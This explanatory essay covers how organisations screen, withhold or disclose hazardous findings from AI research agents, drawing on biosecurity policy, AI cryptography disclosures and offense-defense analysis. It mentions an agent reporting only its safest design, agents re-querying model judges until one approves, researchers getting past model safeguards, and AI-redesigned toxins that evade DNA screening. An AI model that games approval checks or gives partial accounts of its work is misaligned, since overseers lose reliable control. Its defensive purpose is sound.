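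Readers can also no longer rely on the quality of the writing to spot bad work. Terence Tao told Live Science (*'Proof by intimidation'*) that a terrible mathematician would once have been a terrible writer too, so a reader could often tell from the writing that something was wrong. AI's arguments look convincing whether or not they are correct. Bad writing is not a reliable sign of error either, since experts said they would have thrown away papers in the October release that may turn out to be right.

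Some people can't ignore the papers. A doctoral student whose thesis problem appears in the batch has to find out whether the solution works, even if the publisher has clearly marked it as unverified. Harvard CMSA recommends that mathematicians receive credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. This would reward some of the work, but not the weeks someone spends checking a proof that turns out to be wrong.

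The case for releasing labelled raw results is strongest when there are few of them and the publisher has already done the quick checks. It is weak for hundreds at once, because many readers then spend a lot of time to save the publisher a little. A publisher could instead release findings in small groups, wait for specialists to report on each group, and stop if the specialists find more faults than the publisher's own sample had suggested.

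## How are hazardous findings recognised before release?

A finding can pass every check for errors and still be dangerous to publish, so reviewers have to assess separately what other people could do with it. They have to do this early, because an agent may produce something hazardous long before it writes a paper. US biologists have had a written list of worrying experiments since 2004. The US government replaced its rules on such work in July 2026, but the new rules leave out much of what AI research agents do.

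### Kinds of information hazard

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from true information that spreads or might spread. Bostrom, a philosopher, describes six ways in which information can carry such a risk, and three of them matter most for research:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a nuclear weapon.
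- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Sometimes it is enough to show that a thing can be done, because a capable group can then work out the rest.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has countless options to search through, and a document that picks out the most promising ones shortens the search.

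The other three are template hazards (bad examples that people copy), signalling hazards (what a message reveals about its sender) and evocation hazards (wording that stirs up harmful states of mind).

Attention hazards are easy to miss in agents' work. An agent can read thousands of papers and rank the methods in them, so its survey could be hazardous even if it contained no new facts. A reviewer who asked only whether the information was already public would let it through. Announcements can create idea hazards, just as papers can. If a company announced that its model had broken a widely used cipher, others would learn that the attack was possible, even if the company kept the method secret.

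Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects. Information can strengthen an enemy, or give many people a dangerous new ability even when there is no particular enemy. It can also help a business competitor, which he counts as a hazard to the firm that loses its advantage. A company's reviewers should keep this last kind out of a safety review, because otherwise they could describe any trade secret as a danger to the public. Bostrom warns that policies that restrict information have often served special interests, and he thinks the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing.

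### The biological criteria

A committee of the US National Academies drew up the 2004 list. In the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), it named seven "experiments of concern", which would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
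- change the range of species that it infects
- help it evade diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted these experiments to require approval from the local biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 US institutions. It left the screening of papers to journals. The National Research Council preferred improving communication between scientists and government over drawing up a list of forbidden research.

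The US government now forbids federal funding for some dual-use biological research. In May 2025 an executive order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy on such research. The office missed the deadline, as the Heritage Foundation complained in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

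The policy bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These largely match the 2004 list, although weapons no longer have their own entry. The 2026 list also covers making people, animals or plants more susceptible to an agent, and recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct. Second, it must be capable of causing serious harm to society, which under the policy's definition can include an information hazard.

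Research that only might produce one of the outcomes can still receive funding after an independent review. An outcome counts if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but very unlikely. Almost any result has some imaginable misuse, so reviewers of agents' findings could use the same threshold.

By late 2026 the new policy had replaced the old one, but funders were still working out how to apply it. In July the NIH, the main US funder of medical research, announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance. In late November Harvard Medical School's regulatory news page, *Immediate*, still listed the policy among future changes and mentioned no NIH guidance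 on it.

Two exemptions matter for AI research agents. First, the ban does not cover purely computational work, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Second, the policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the 2025 order had asked for a strategy on privately funded research, but the new policy leaves this to a working group. The ban would therefore not cover an AI company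 that paid for its own agents to design organisms on a computer.

The exemption for computational work is easier to defend when months pass between a design and an experiment. An agent connected to a robotic laboratory could go from one to the other in a day. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing policy does not address the dual-use concerns of giving capable models access to such laboratories. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would add a checkpoint between design and experiment. Nextgov reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter in June 2026 asking lawmakers to make this screening mandatory. According to Harvard Medical School, researchers with NIH funding must buy from suppliers that follow the national screening policy by July 2027.

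Experts disagree about whether the new rules are too strict. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease specialists fear the rules will weaken preparations for future outbreaks. Critics of the older policies thought them too weak. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the federal panel responsible for risky experiments after 2017 reviewed only a handful and allowed almost all of them. It also says the panel never saw the coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that it should have reviewed. If so, the wording of the criteria made little difference, because nobody referred the work to the panel.

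### Four checks during a project

An organisation can reduce this risk by having several people and systems look for hazards at different times. A screening procedure for agents' research could have four checks, partly modelled on the US policy.

1. Before the run, the person responsible for the project completes a self-declaration. Under the US policy, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the research meets the definitions. For an agent, the form should also list the tools, data and laboratories it can reach. A person has to sign it. Under the US policy, a deliberately false statement can cost a scientist federal life sciences funding for up to five years.
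2. During the run, an automated filter reads the agent's plans, notes and intermediate results. It reads everything again when the agent finishes, including the code, the data and the abandoned attempts. The filter should be able to pause the run without waiting for a person.
3. When the filter or a person raises a flag, an expert in the subject examines the work while the run is paused. The expert decides whether the concern is real, and whether the agent could answer the research question in a safer way.
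4. If the expert is concerned or unsure, a committee decides whether the project may continue. It looks at the finding again before external release. Under the US policy, an institution's committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest, and an independent federal body then reviews the project.

The person who signed the declaration must update it if the research changes direction. The US Government requires scientists to halt work that may have become dangerous gain-of-function research and to report it within 24 hours. That deadline is quick for a human team, but an agent could do a great deal more work in 24 hours, so it has to stop before anyone writes the report.

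Screening only the final manuscript is too late. By then the dangerous material may be in logs, on shared drives and in the records of outside services that the agent used. In biology, the organism itself may already exist. The manuscript may also leave out the most dangerous material. For example, an agent might try 50 designs and write up only the safest, with the other 49 still in its files. People who have paid for a project and are proud of the result will also find it harder to give up than a proposal.

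A final check is still necessary because some hazards only become clear when the results are complete. Organisations that want a reliable one have to provide it themselves, since the policy gives this check little force. The government only suggests that journals consider stricter review for such papers, and ASPR, the federal health agency, explains in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that the policy isn't meant to impede publication of basic or applied research.

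### What the filter's flags are worth

When hazardous findings are rare, most of the filter's warnings will be false, even if the filter is good. Suppose, for illustration, that agents produce 1,000 findings, of which five are hazardous, and that the filter catches 90% of the hazardous findings and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. On average, it will flag about 54 findings, of which about 50 will be harmless.

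| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 49.75 | 54.25 |
| Passed | 0.5 | 945.25 | 945.75 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The filter flags about 54 findings, of which four or five are real hazards. If each flag takes three hours to review, one expert would need about 163 hours, or roughly four weeks, compared with 3,000 hours to read everything. But the expert must examine about 12 flagged findings for every real hazard, and after dismissing 20 false alarms may dismiss the next flag too quickly. Organisations should therefore rotate this work and ask for a written reason whenever an expert clears a flag.

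If a filter has a 10% chance of missing each hazardous finding, it will miss an average of 0.5 out of five. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the five gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and one may be enough to do serious damage.

Random sampling works well for estimating how many papers in a batch contain errors, but it is likely to miss a rare hazard. If experts read a random 59 of the 946 findings that passed the filter, they have about a 6% chance of seeing a particular hazardous finding that the filter missed. The US Government allows its independent body to audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say that their work is not dangerous. Even at the maximum rate, a particular false declaration would have a 75% chance of not being audited. The threat of an audit may deter scientists from lying, but it does not prevent honest mistakes.

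Sorting findings by subject helps more. A batch about pathogens may contain many more hazards than a batch of pure mathematics, which may contain none. If 50 of 1,000 findings were hazardous, the same filter would raise about 93 flags, and nearly half of them would be correct. An organisation could send all findings in its riskiest subjects to experts and use the filter for the rest.

Testers also have to check whether the filter really catches 90% of hazardous findings. Five real hazards are too few to tell, so they should add known examples, such as published cases that experts already consider hazardous. Even then, the result may be imprecise. If the filter catches 18 of 20 test cases, its true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%.

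### Hazards that are hard to see in agents' work

Findings that are harmless separately may be hazardous together. One might describe a material, another a way to produce it cheaply, and a third a way to avoid detection. Bostrom points out that people making biological weapons would draw on virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry. Defence reviewers already look for harmless facts that reveal a secret in combination, but they usually review one text at a time. A batch of 1,000 findings contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and any finding might also combine with a paper someone else published years ago.

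Reviewers cannot read every combination of findings, but they can group findings by what they would help someone to do and read each group together, even if the findings come from different projects. They can also keep a register of sensitive findings already released and check each new one against it, asking which steps a malicious reader would still lack after reading the new finding. Without the register, an organisation could release all the steps over a year, with a different reviewer approving each one.

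Another AI agent could search for dangerous combinations much faster than people can. But its report would be an attention hazard, because it would list the most promising ways to do harm. Bostrom notes that the better people become at identifying their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. The organisation would have to restrict access to the report and the register at least as strictly as access to the findings.

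Reviewers may also fail to recognise a hazard outside their own field. A human research group usually stays within a subject that its members' colleagues understand, while an agent working on an optimisation problem can borrow a method from chemistry. The organisation should choose experts based on what the finding contains, not on which department ran the agent. If nobody on staff is competent to judge the finding, the organisation should withhold it until a qualified outsider has reviewed it under a confidentiality agreement.

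Bostrom thinks scholars are very likely to be biased in favour of their own subject, and suggests that less prejudiced outsiders help decide which knowledge to promote. The US Government intends its independent review body to include specialists in cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics as well as biologists. It also encourages institutions to include members of the public on their local committees. Outsiders may not follow the technical details, but they can ask who would want the result and why.

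A filter built on the same model as the agent may miss the same dangers as the agent, as well as the same errors. Jimenez and colleagues warn that science becomes less diverse when many groups use the same models, and that the risk grows when people also use those models to evaluate research. They are concerned about originality, but the same reasoning applies to safety.

In the example above, adding a second, equally accurate filter whose mistakes were independent of the first's would reduce the average number of missed hazards from 0.5 to 0.05 and raise the number of false flags from about 50 to 97. If the second filter missed exactly the same hazards as the first, it would catch no additional hazards. The organisation should test both filters on the same known examples and count how often they fail on the same ones. Even a simple search for listed pathogens and chemicals may add more protection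 than a second copy of the same model.

Some AI research is hard to classify because it advances both safety and capability. Chen and colleagues used agents to find training methods that reduce bad behaviour, but a developer could use much the same process to make a model better at something dangerous. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably helps anyone who gives it instructions. The biological lists are little help in classifying this research because they describe changes to organisms.

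Reviewers can ask who would gain most from a finding. Bostrom gives the example of weapons that destroy electronics. The United States depends unusually heavily on electronics, so these weapons would help its enemies more than they helped the United States, which might therefore choose not to develop them. For an AI method, reviewers could ask whether defenders can use it sooner than attackers, and whether leading developers already have something equivalent. They should also ask the researchers to test the trained model for dangerous abilities, since a paper about safety may report only the safety scores. The answers will often be uncertain, and reviewers should not assume a finding is safe to release because the paper has "safety" in its title.

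### What researchers report now

Research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks gives some idea of how well scientists recognise hazards in their own work. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. Each presented a system in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of an attack, so the potential for misuse was obvious.

Happe and Cito found that only 57% of the papers they examined mentioned that people could misuse the system, and 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. They counted three kinds of countermeasure: reporting a vulnerability or bypass to those responsible, restricting access to the system, and advising defenders specifically about AI attackers. If they had also counted general security advice, more papers would have qualified, since 31% had some advice for defenders.

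The researchers took much more care over their own experiments. In 91% of the papers they described at least one protection, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. This kept the agent from damaging other systems during the study, but would not stop a criminal from using it afterwards. They published their code with 39% of the papers, and in another 11% they printed prompts that an attacker could use. They said they had withheld or restricted the code for security reasons in only 7%.

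In 17% of the papers, the researchers got around a model's safeguards, and none of those papers mentioned telling the model's developer. Only two papers acknowledged that better models would make the system described more dangerous. An attacker can later connect the published code to a better model, so a reviewer who tests the system only with current models may underestimate the hazard.

Happe and Cito measured what the papers reported, and some researchers may have taken precautions without describing them. One of the two authors coded the papers first, two AI models then coded them as a check, and both authors reviewed the disagreements. The results still suggest that an organisation should not rely on researchers to bring up misuse themselves. A form that asks about it directly would probably get answers from more than the 57% who volunteered one, but it would not ensure that anyone acted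 on those answers.

Most of the papers also predate the stricter rules that security conferences introduced for 2026. Six leading conferences now reserve the right to reject a paper that fails their ethics requirements. One of them, USENIX Security, requires authors to describe how they have reduced the risks or list any that remain. These rules take effect when authors submit a paper, when the code may already be online, and they do not apply to authors who only post a preprint.

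## When should a hazardous finding be withheld, cut or shared with only a few?

When reviewers decide that a finding is hazardous, the organisation still has several options. It can:

- release everything, perhaps after warning the people affected
- delay the release until a defence exists
- publish the finding without the dangerous methods or data
- make a limited release, which gives the sensitive parts only to vetted recipients
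- release nothing.

The right choice depends mainly on whether defenders can use the information before attackers do, and on how soon someone else will discover it. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this choice in 2026, after their models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data secure. In July, Anthropic published its main results in full. By December, both companies were withholding the methods behind more serious findings.

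### Cuts, stages and vetted access

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, the board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the methods and mutations. People with a good reason to see the details would receive them privately.

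But nobody had a system for deciding who those people were. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board changed its mind, voting unanimously in favour of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June. An organisation that may need limited release should therefore decide who can receive sensitive findings before it has any.

Leaving out a single fact is simpler. In 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California health department reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. They withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no available antitoxin would work against it. Other laboratories later found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The sequence has since become public. The cut was sensible given what Barash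 and Arnon believed, but it made their mistake harder for outsiders to discover.

Cutting part of a finding achieves little if readers can easily work out what is missing. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of encryption software. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) recalls that the engineer Phil Karn could send a printed book of encryption code abroad but needed a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk. AI agents make missing parts easier to reconstruct. Before publishing a shortened paper, an organisation could test whether a capable model in a secure environment can restore what was cut.

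OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version in February and larger ones in May and August while it watched for misuse. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and released the full model. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full model in August. Releasing in stages gave OpenAI time to look for harm, but it could not control when others would have the technology. Staged release is also suitable only when the first misuse would be tolerable, so it would be reckless for a method of making a pathogen.

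A 2025 study by Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft, combined a delay with limited release. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. The team used AI protein-design tools to rewrite known toxins so that they might still work but would no longer resemble the originals, and found that the software missed many of them. The researchers worked only on computers and made no toxins. Before publishing, they told the suppliers privately and helped improve the software, which then caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. They gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation that vets each person who asks for them.

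The study helped defenders before most attackers heard about it, although the improved software still missed some variants. It also let a body with no stake in the research decide who got access. In early 2026 biosecurity researchers proposed in *Science* grading access to data too, using "biosecurity data levels" modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would remain open. The strictest controls would apply to data that could teach a model how genetic changes make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. This would depend on someone classifying the data correctly before it becomes public.

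### Three cryptography findings

Anthropic's first finding concerned HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme (a way for a computer to confirm who sent something). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, since a large enough one could break much of today's encryption. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model took about 60 hours to find a better attack on HAWK. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The second finding was an attack that worked only on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

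Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It also gave advance copies of its work to the US government and industry partners, but its account doesn't include the date, so it is unclear who heard first. On 28 July it published both papers in full and announced the HAWK attack on the standards agency's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Full release was easy to justify because nobody was relying on HAWK for protection yet, and the standards process exists to find such faults before anyone relies on a scheme.

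Anthropic was more cautious with its next results, which concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main new standards. On 16 November it shared them with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) describes CIRG as 21 researchers who give independent advice on how to disclose a weakness. Anthropic published the papers on 30 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than existing attacks on the standards.

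The secret leaked during those two weeks. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a scrambled version of its title, and someone had unscrambled it by the next morning. One critic, Elliot Glazer, blamed the secrecy for unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, instead blames people who speculated instead of waiting, though she notes that the launch of CIRG itself fed the rumours. The result turned out to be harmless for now, but Anthropic had good reason to ask outside experts before assuming so, and their opinion was worth a two-week delay.

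The third case was more serious. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

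Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to the new standards. It also told them to find and remove several older methods, without saying that anyone had broken them. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

Outsiders immediately tried to work out what the companies had found. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of methods that includes the widely used P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident, because the NSA had recommended the same alternatives before and might have given this advice without any new attack. But the security expert Bruce Schneier then wrote that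 a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which does not always mean that an attack is practical.

If that is right, the companies kept the method secret but not the target. They could hardly have hidden the target too, because defenders need to know what to replace, although attackers can use the same information to decide where to look.

### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

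Computer security has a standard compromise between secrecy and publication called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually works as follows:

1. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever maintains the product.
2. The maintainer confirms the flaw and prepares a fix.
3. The two agree on a date for making it public, sometimes with help from an intermediary.
4. The maintainer distributes the fix.
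5. The finder publishes the details, often after giving users time to install it.

The finder normally sets a deadline and publishes once it passes, even if there is no fix, because a maintainer who could keep the flaw secret forever would have less reason to repair it. The CERT Coordination Center, an intermediary at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the maintainer fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero generally waits another 30 days before publishing the details. When attackers are already using the flaw, it allows only seven days, because secrecy then mainly keeps the victims uninformed.

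AI agents can find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. Anthropic has a public dashboard of bugs found by its models, with separate severity ratings from Claude, an outside security firm and the project's maintainer. The outside firm helps stop false reports from wasting maintainers' time. But a volunteer who receives 50 accurate reports at once may be unable to meet the same deadline for all of them. The finder could report the most dangerous flaws first and count each deadline from when the maintainer receives that report.

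Disclosure of cryptographic weaknesses is harder to schedule, because nobody maintains every product that uses the same mathematics. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* reports that post-quantum encryption protects 52% of the secure connections started by its Firefox browser, two years after Firefox began supporting it. Matishak and Martin report that US government agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum standards, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by mid-2027.

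A 90-day deadline would therefore expose many people who had no realistic chance to prepare. But the joint statement sets no date, which gives slow organisations an excuse to delay. The companies could instead tie publication to defenders' progress. For example, int08h reports that on 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys from the authorities that vouch for websites. Dates like this would be natural times to review how much to release.

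### When does publication help defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) studied this question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They compared how much a publication would help people who want to cause harm with how much it would help people who want to prevent it. Their analysis depends on several factors:

- whether attackers or defenders would soon have the knowledge anyway
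- how well each side can understand and apply it
- how many people would work on a defence if they knew about the problem
- whether an effective defence is possible
- how easily that defence can reach everyone who needs it.

These factors usually favour disclosing a software flaw, because many skilled people can work on a fix and an update can reach millions of computers within days. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the same is true of AI research. If somebody publishes a better way to imitate a person's voice, no software update can fully protect the public from being fooled by it.

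For HAWK, all the relevant factors favoured publication. Its designers could respond immediately, and there were no deployed systems to attack. The December weaknesses are a harder case. Effective replacements exist, which is a reason to warn people, but installing them takes years, which is a reason to withhold the method. Publishing the warning without the method was therefore defensible, even though the warning itself revealed some information.

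The framework gives no formula for weighing the factors, and a developer may be a poor judge of what attackers already know. But it does give reviewers a useful test. Before delaying a finding, they should be able to name the defence they are waiting for, who will build it and how it will reach the people at risk. If no defence is likely, they will face the same decision when the delay ends.

### The most optimistic group decides

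An organisation's caution may not matter if several others have made the same discovery. Suppose ten independent groups each have a hazardous finding that they should all keep secret, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, even after careful thought.

If ten groups have the same hazardous finding and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes it is therefore about 65%. Reducing this to 5% would require each group to have only about a 0.5% chance of wrongly publishing.

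Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if nobody is malicious or careless, because the group that most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. The problem gets worse as more groups make the discovery.

They propose that each group give weight to what the others would decide, for example by following a majority vote. If at least six of the ten groups had to agree before any of them published, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 0.015%. Giving every group a veto would block too many useful findings. If each group had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a useful finding, at least one would block it 65% of the time.

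These figures change when the deciders are copies of one AI model. Exact copies that receive the same information reach the same answer, so either all ten release the finding or none do. The chance of a wrong release falls from 65% to 10%, but taking a vote no longer reduces it.

| Ten deciders, each wrong 10% of the time | At least one wrongly chooses release | At least six wrongly choose release |
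|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 0.015% |
| Some errors shared | 45% | 5% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, all ten deciders make the same mistake on 5% of hazardous findings. On the rest they err independently, at a rate that keeps each one's overall error rate at 10%. Real copies of a model probably fall somewhere in this range, because their answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a panel in which nine model judges were worth about two independent votes, which suggests that adding more copies would not help much.

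Because the model's answers vary, a researcher or an agent that wants permission can also ask it repeatedly and act on the first "yes". If the answers were independent, ten attempts would raise the risk back to the original 65%. An organisation should fix the number of attempts in advance and keep every answer. It should also expect identical models at different companies to approve the same kinds of hazardous finding.

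Anthropic and OpenAI avoided the curse between themselves by coordinating what they disclosed. Coordination only works among groups that know about each other, and another laboratory may have found the same weaknesses without telling anyone.

### The case for openness

The possibility of rediscovery is also one of the best arguments for publishing. Suppose hostile groups have a combined 5% chance of finding a withheld weakness in any given month. The chance that they find it is about 46% within a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and about 71% within two. Withholding the finding gives defenders more time, which helps only if they use it.

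*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within a few laboratories or one country. Goldwasser, a prize-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports responsible disclosure of weaknesses but not slowing the research. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of CIRG, likewise thinks AI models must look for weaknesses so that defenders find them before adversaries do.

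According to a report in The Information quoted by int08h, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". A pause is reasonable while a company improves the security of its own computers, because thieves could otherwise steal any method its AI found. But a permanent ban would leave the search to people with worse intentions.

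Secrecy can also deprive defenders of help from people they never thought to ask. The botulinum researchers could not list in advance every laboratory that might find a working antitoxin. Publishing failed attacks is also useful, and much safer than publishing successful ones. CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Chris Peikert, a CIRG member, said in an opinion article quoted by Coin Insider that uncertainty could lead people to abandon sound systems.

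Limited release also treats defenders unequally. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet security company Cloudflare, said that somebody had briefed his company but that he could not share all the details (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Mozilla, whose Firefox browser protects many people, was not told what the discoveries were. Its engineers had to assume that well-resourced states might now be able to break at least one widely used system, so they began changing Firefox.

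Everyone else received inconsistent advice. Prince told people to assume that anything using RSA, another common method, needed replacing. The NSA's guidance suggested that RSA with larger keys could serve as a stopgap. Someone who knew the weakness could have chosen between the two recommendations.

Another disadvantage of telling a government first is that it may keep the weakness secret and use it for spying. The NSA, for example, protects American systems but also spies on foreign ones. Its public warning is some evidence that it put defence first in this case. But a company that tells only one government has to trust that government to put defence first every time, and people in other countries may not share that trust.

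Finally, outsiders cannot check whether a secret finding is as dangerous as its owner claims, or whether the owner is hiding something embarrassing. Governments have used security as a reason to control research. According to int08h, in the 1980s the NSA wanted a standing committee to review academic papers on cryptography before publication. A company can also gain prestige by hinting at powerful results that no outsider is allowed to examine.

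Independent experts can provide some of the missing scrutiny without making the finding public, as CIRG did for the lattice papers. They need to see the evidence itself and should be free to say publicly that they disagree with the company.

The case for withholding the most dangerous findings still holds, because an organisation can publish a withheld finding later but cannot take back a published one. This difference matters most when the possible harm is very large and no defence is available. It matters much less when attackers may already have the method, because withholding the finding can then also cause irreversible harm.

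### Alignment findings that also raise capability

Alignment research can be hazardous even without an obvious attacker, because findings meant to make models safer can also speed up the development of systems that nobody knows how to control. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as a step towards safer AI. The technique later helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT.

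In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. It was concerned that its work could advance AI capabilities. It also wanted its researchers to follow ideas without having to ask at every step whether they were safe to share.

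Under MIRI's policy, somebody had to give a reason to publish a result, whereas academic rules ordinarily require a reason to withhold one. This protects against hazards that become clear only later, and it makes a single optimistic researcher less likely to release something hazardous by mistake. But in 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had begun under this policy had largely failed to meet its hopes. Outsiders had seen little of the work, so they could not correct it or learn much from the failure.

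Openness is especially valuable for safety methods, because other researchers are more likely to find a flaw in a method if they can try to defeat it. They cannot do that if the developer publishes only a claim that the method works. Competitors also cannot use a method to make their own models safer if one company keeps it secret.

Fewer people need an alignment method than need secure encryption. Only a small number of companies train the most advanced models, so an organisation could share a sensitive method with their safety teams and a few independent testers. This would provide most of the safety benefit while giving everyone else less help in making models more capable. The recipients could still use the method for that purpose, and they are the developers best able to do so.

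An organisation might divide a finding such as Chen and colleagues' automated search for training methods into parts and release them separately. It could publish the tests for deception and the list of methods that failed, which would mainly help people who want safer models. It could share the successful methods more widely once other developers had examined them, and restrict the search software for longer because it has riskier uses. But if the safety claim depended on that software, independent testers would need access to it before anyone relied on the claim.

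## What extra checks do code and datasets need?

The files released with a paper can be unsafe to publish even when the paper itself is safe. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, studied nonexistent software packages that AI models recommend. An attacker can publish malicious code under one of these names and wait for a programmer to install it. Churilov sent a list of names to two security teams, intending to give them time before publishing anything. A day later the list was mistakenly made public in the project's repository, where a reviewer who read only the paper would not have found it, and it stayed there for six months.

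Code runs on other people's computers, and a dataset may contain thousands of records that nobody has opened. Both need checks of their own.

### Code

Agents may leave passwords and digital keys in their scripts and logs. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on GitHub in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in files that connect AI systems to tools, and 2,117 of those were valid.

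Scanning software can recognise many secrets by their format, but *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) warns that existing scanners do not cover passwords in an agent's written instructions or in the output its programs print. A search for secrets should therefore include prompts and logs. If it finds a working key, someone has to cancel it, because deleting the key from the latest version leaves it in the repository's history.

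An agent may also copy code from a public project or reproduce it from training data without recording where it came from. The MIT licence, for example, lets people redistribute code if they keep the copyright notice. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a program built on the code to offer the program's source code under the same licence. Code with no licence generally can't be redistributed without permission. Software can look for matches with public projects, though it may miss code that the agent has rewritten. A person has to decide whether the licences allow the release.

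Working code may still be insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 programming tasks built from 150 real security flaws. The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but no agent wrote code that was both working and secure in more than 25.1%. The tasks all came from places where programmers had already made a dangerous mistake, so the failure rate in ordinary research code may be lower.

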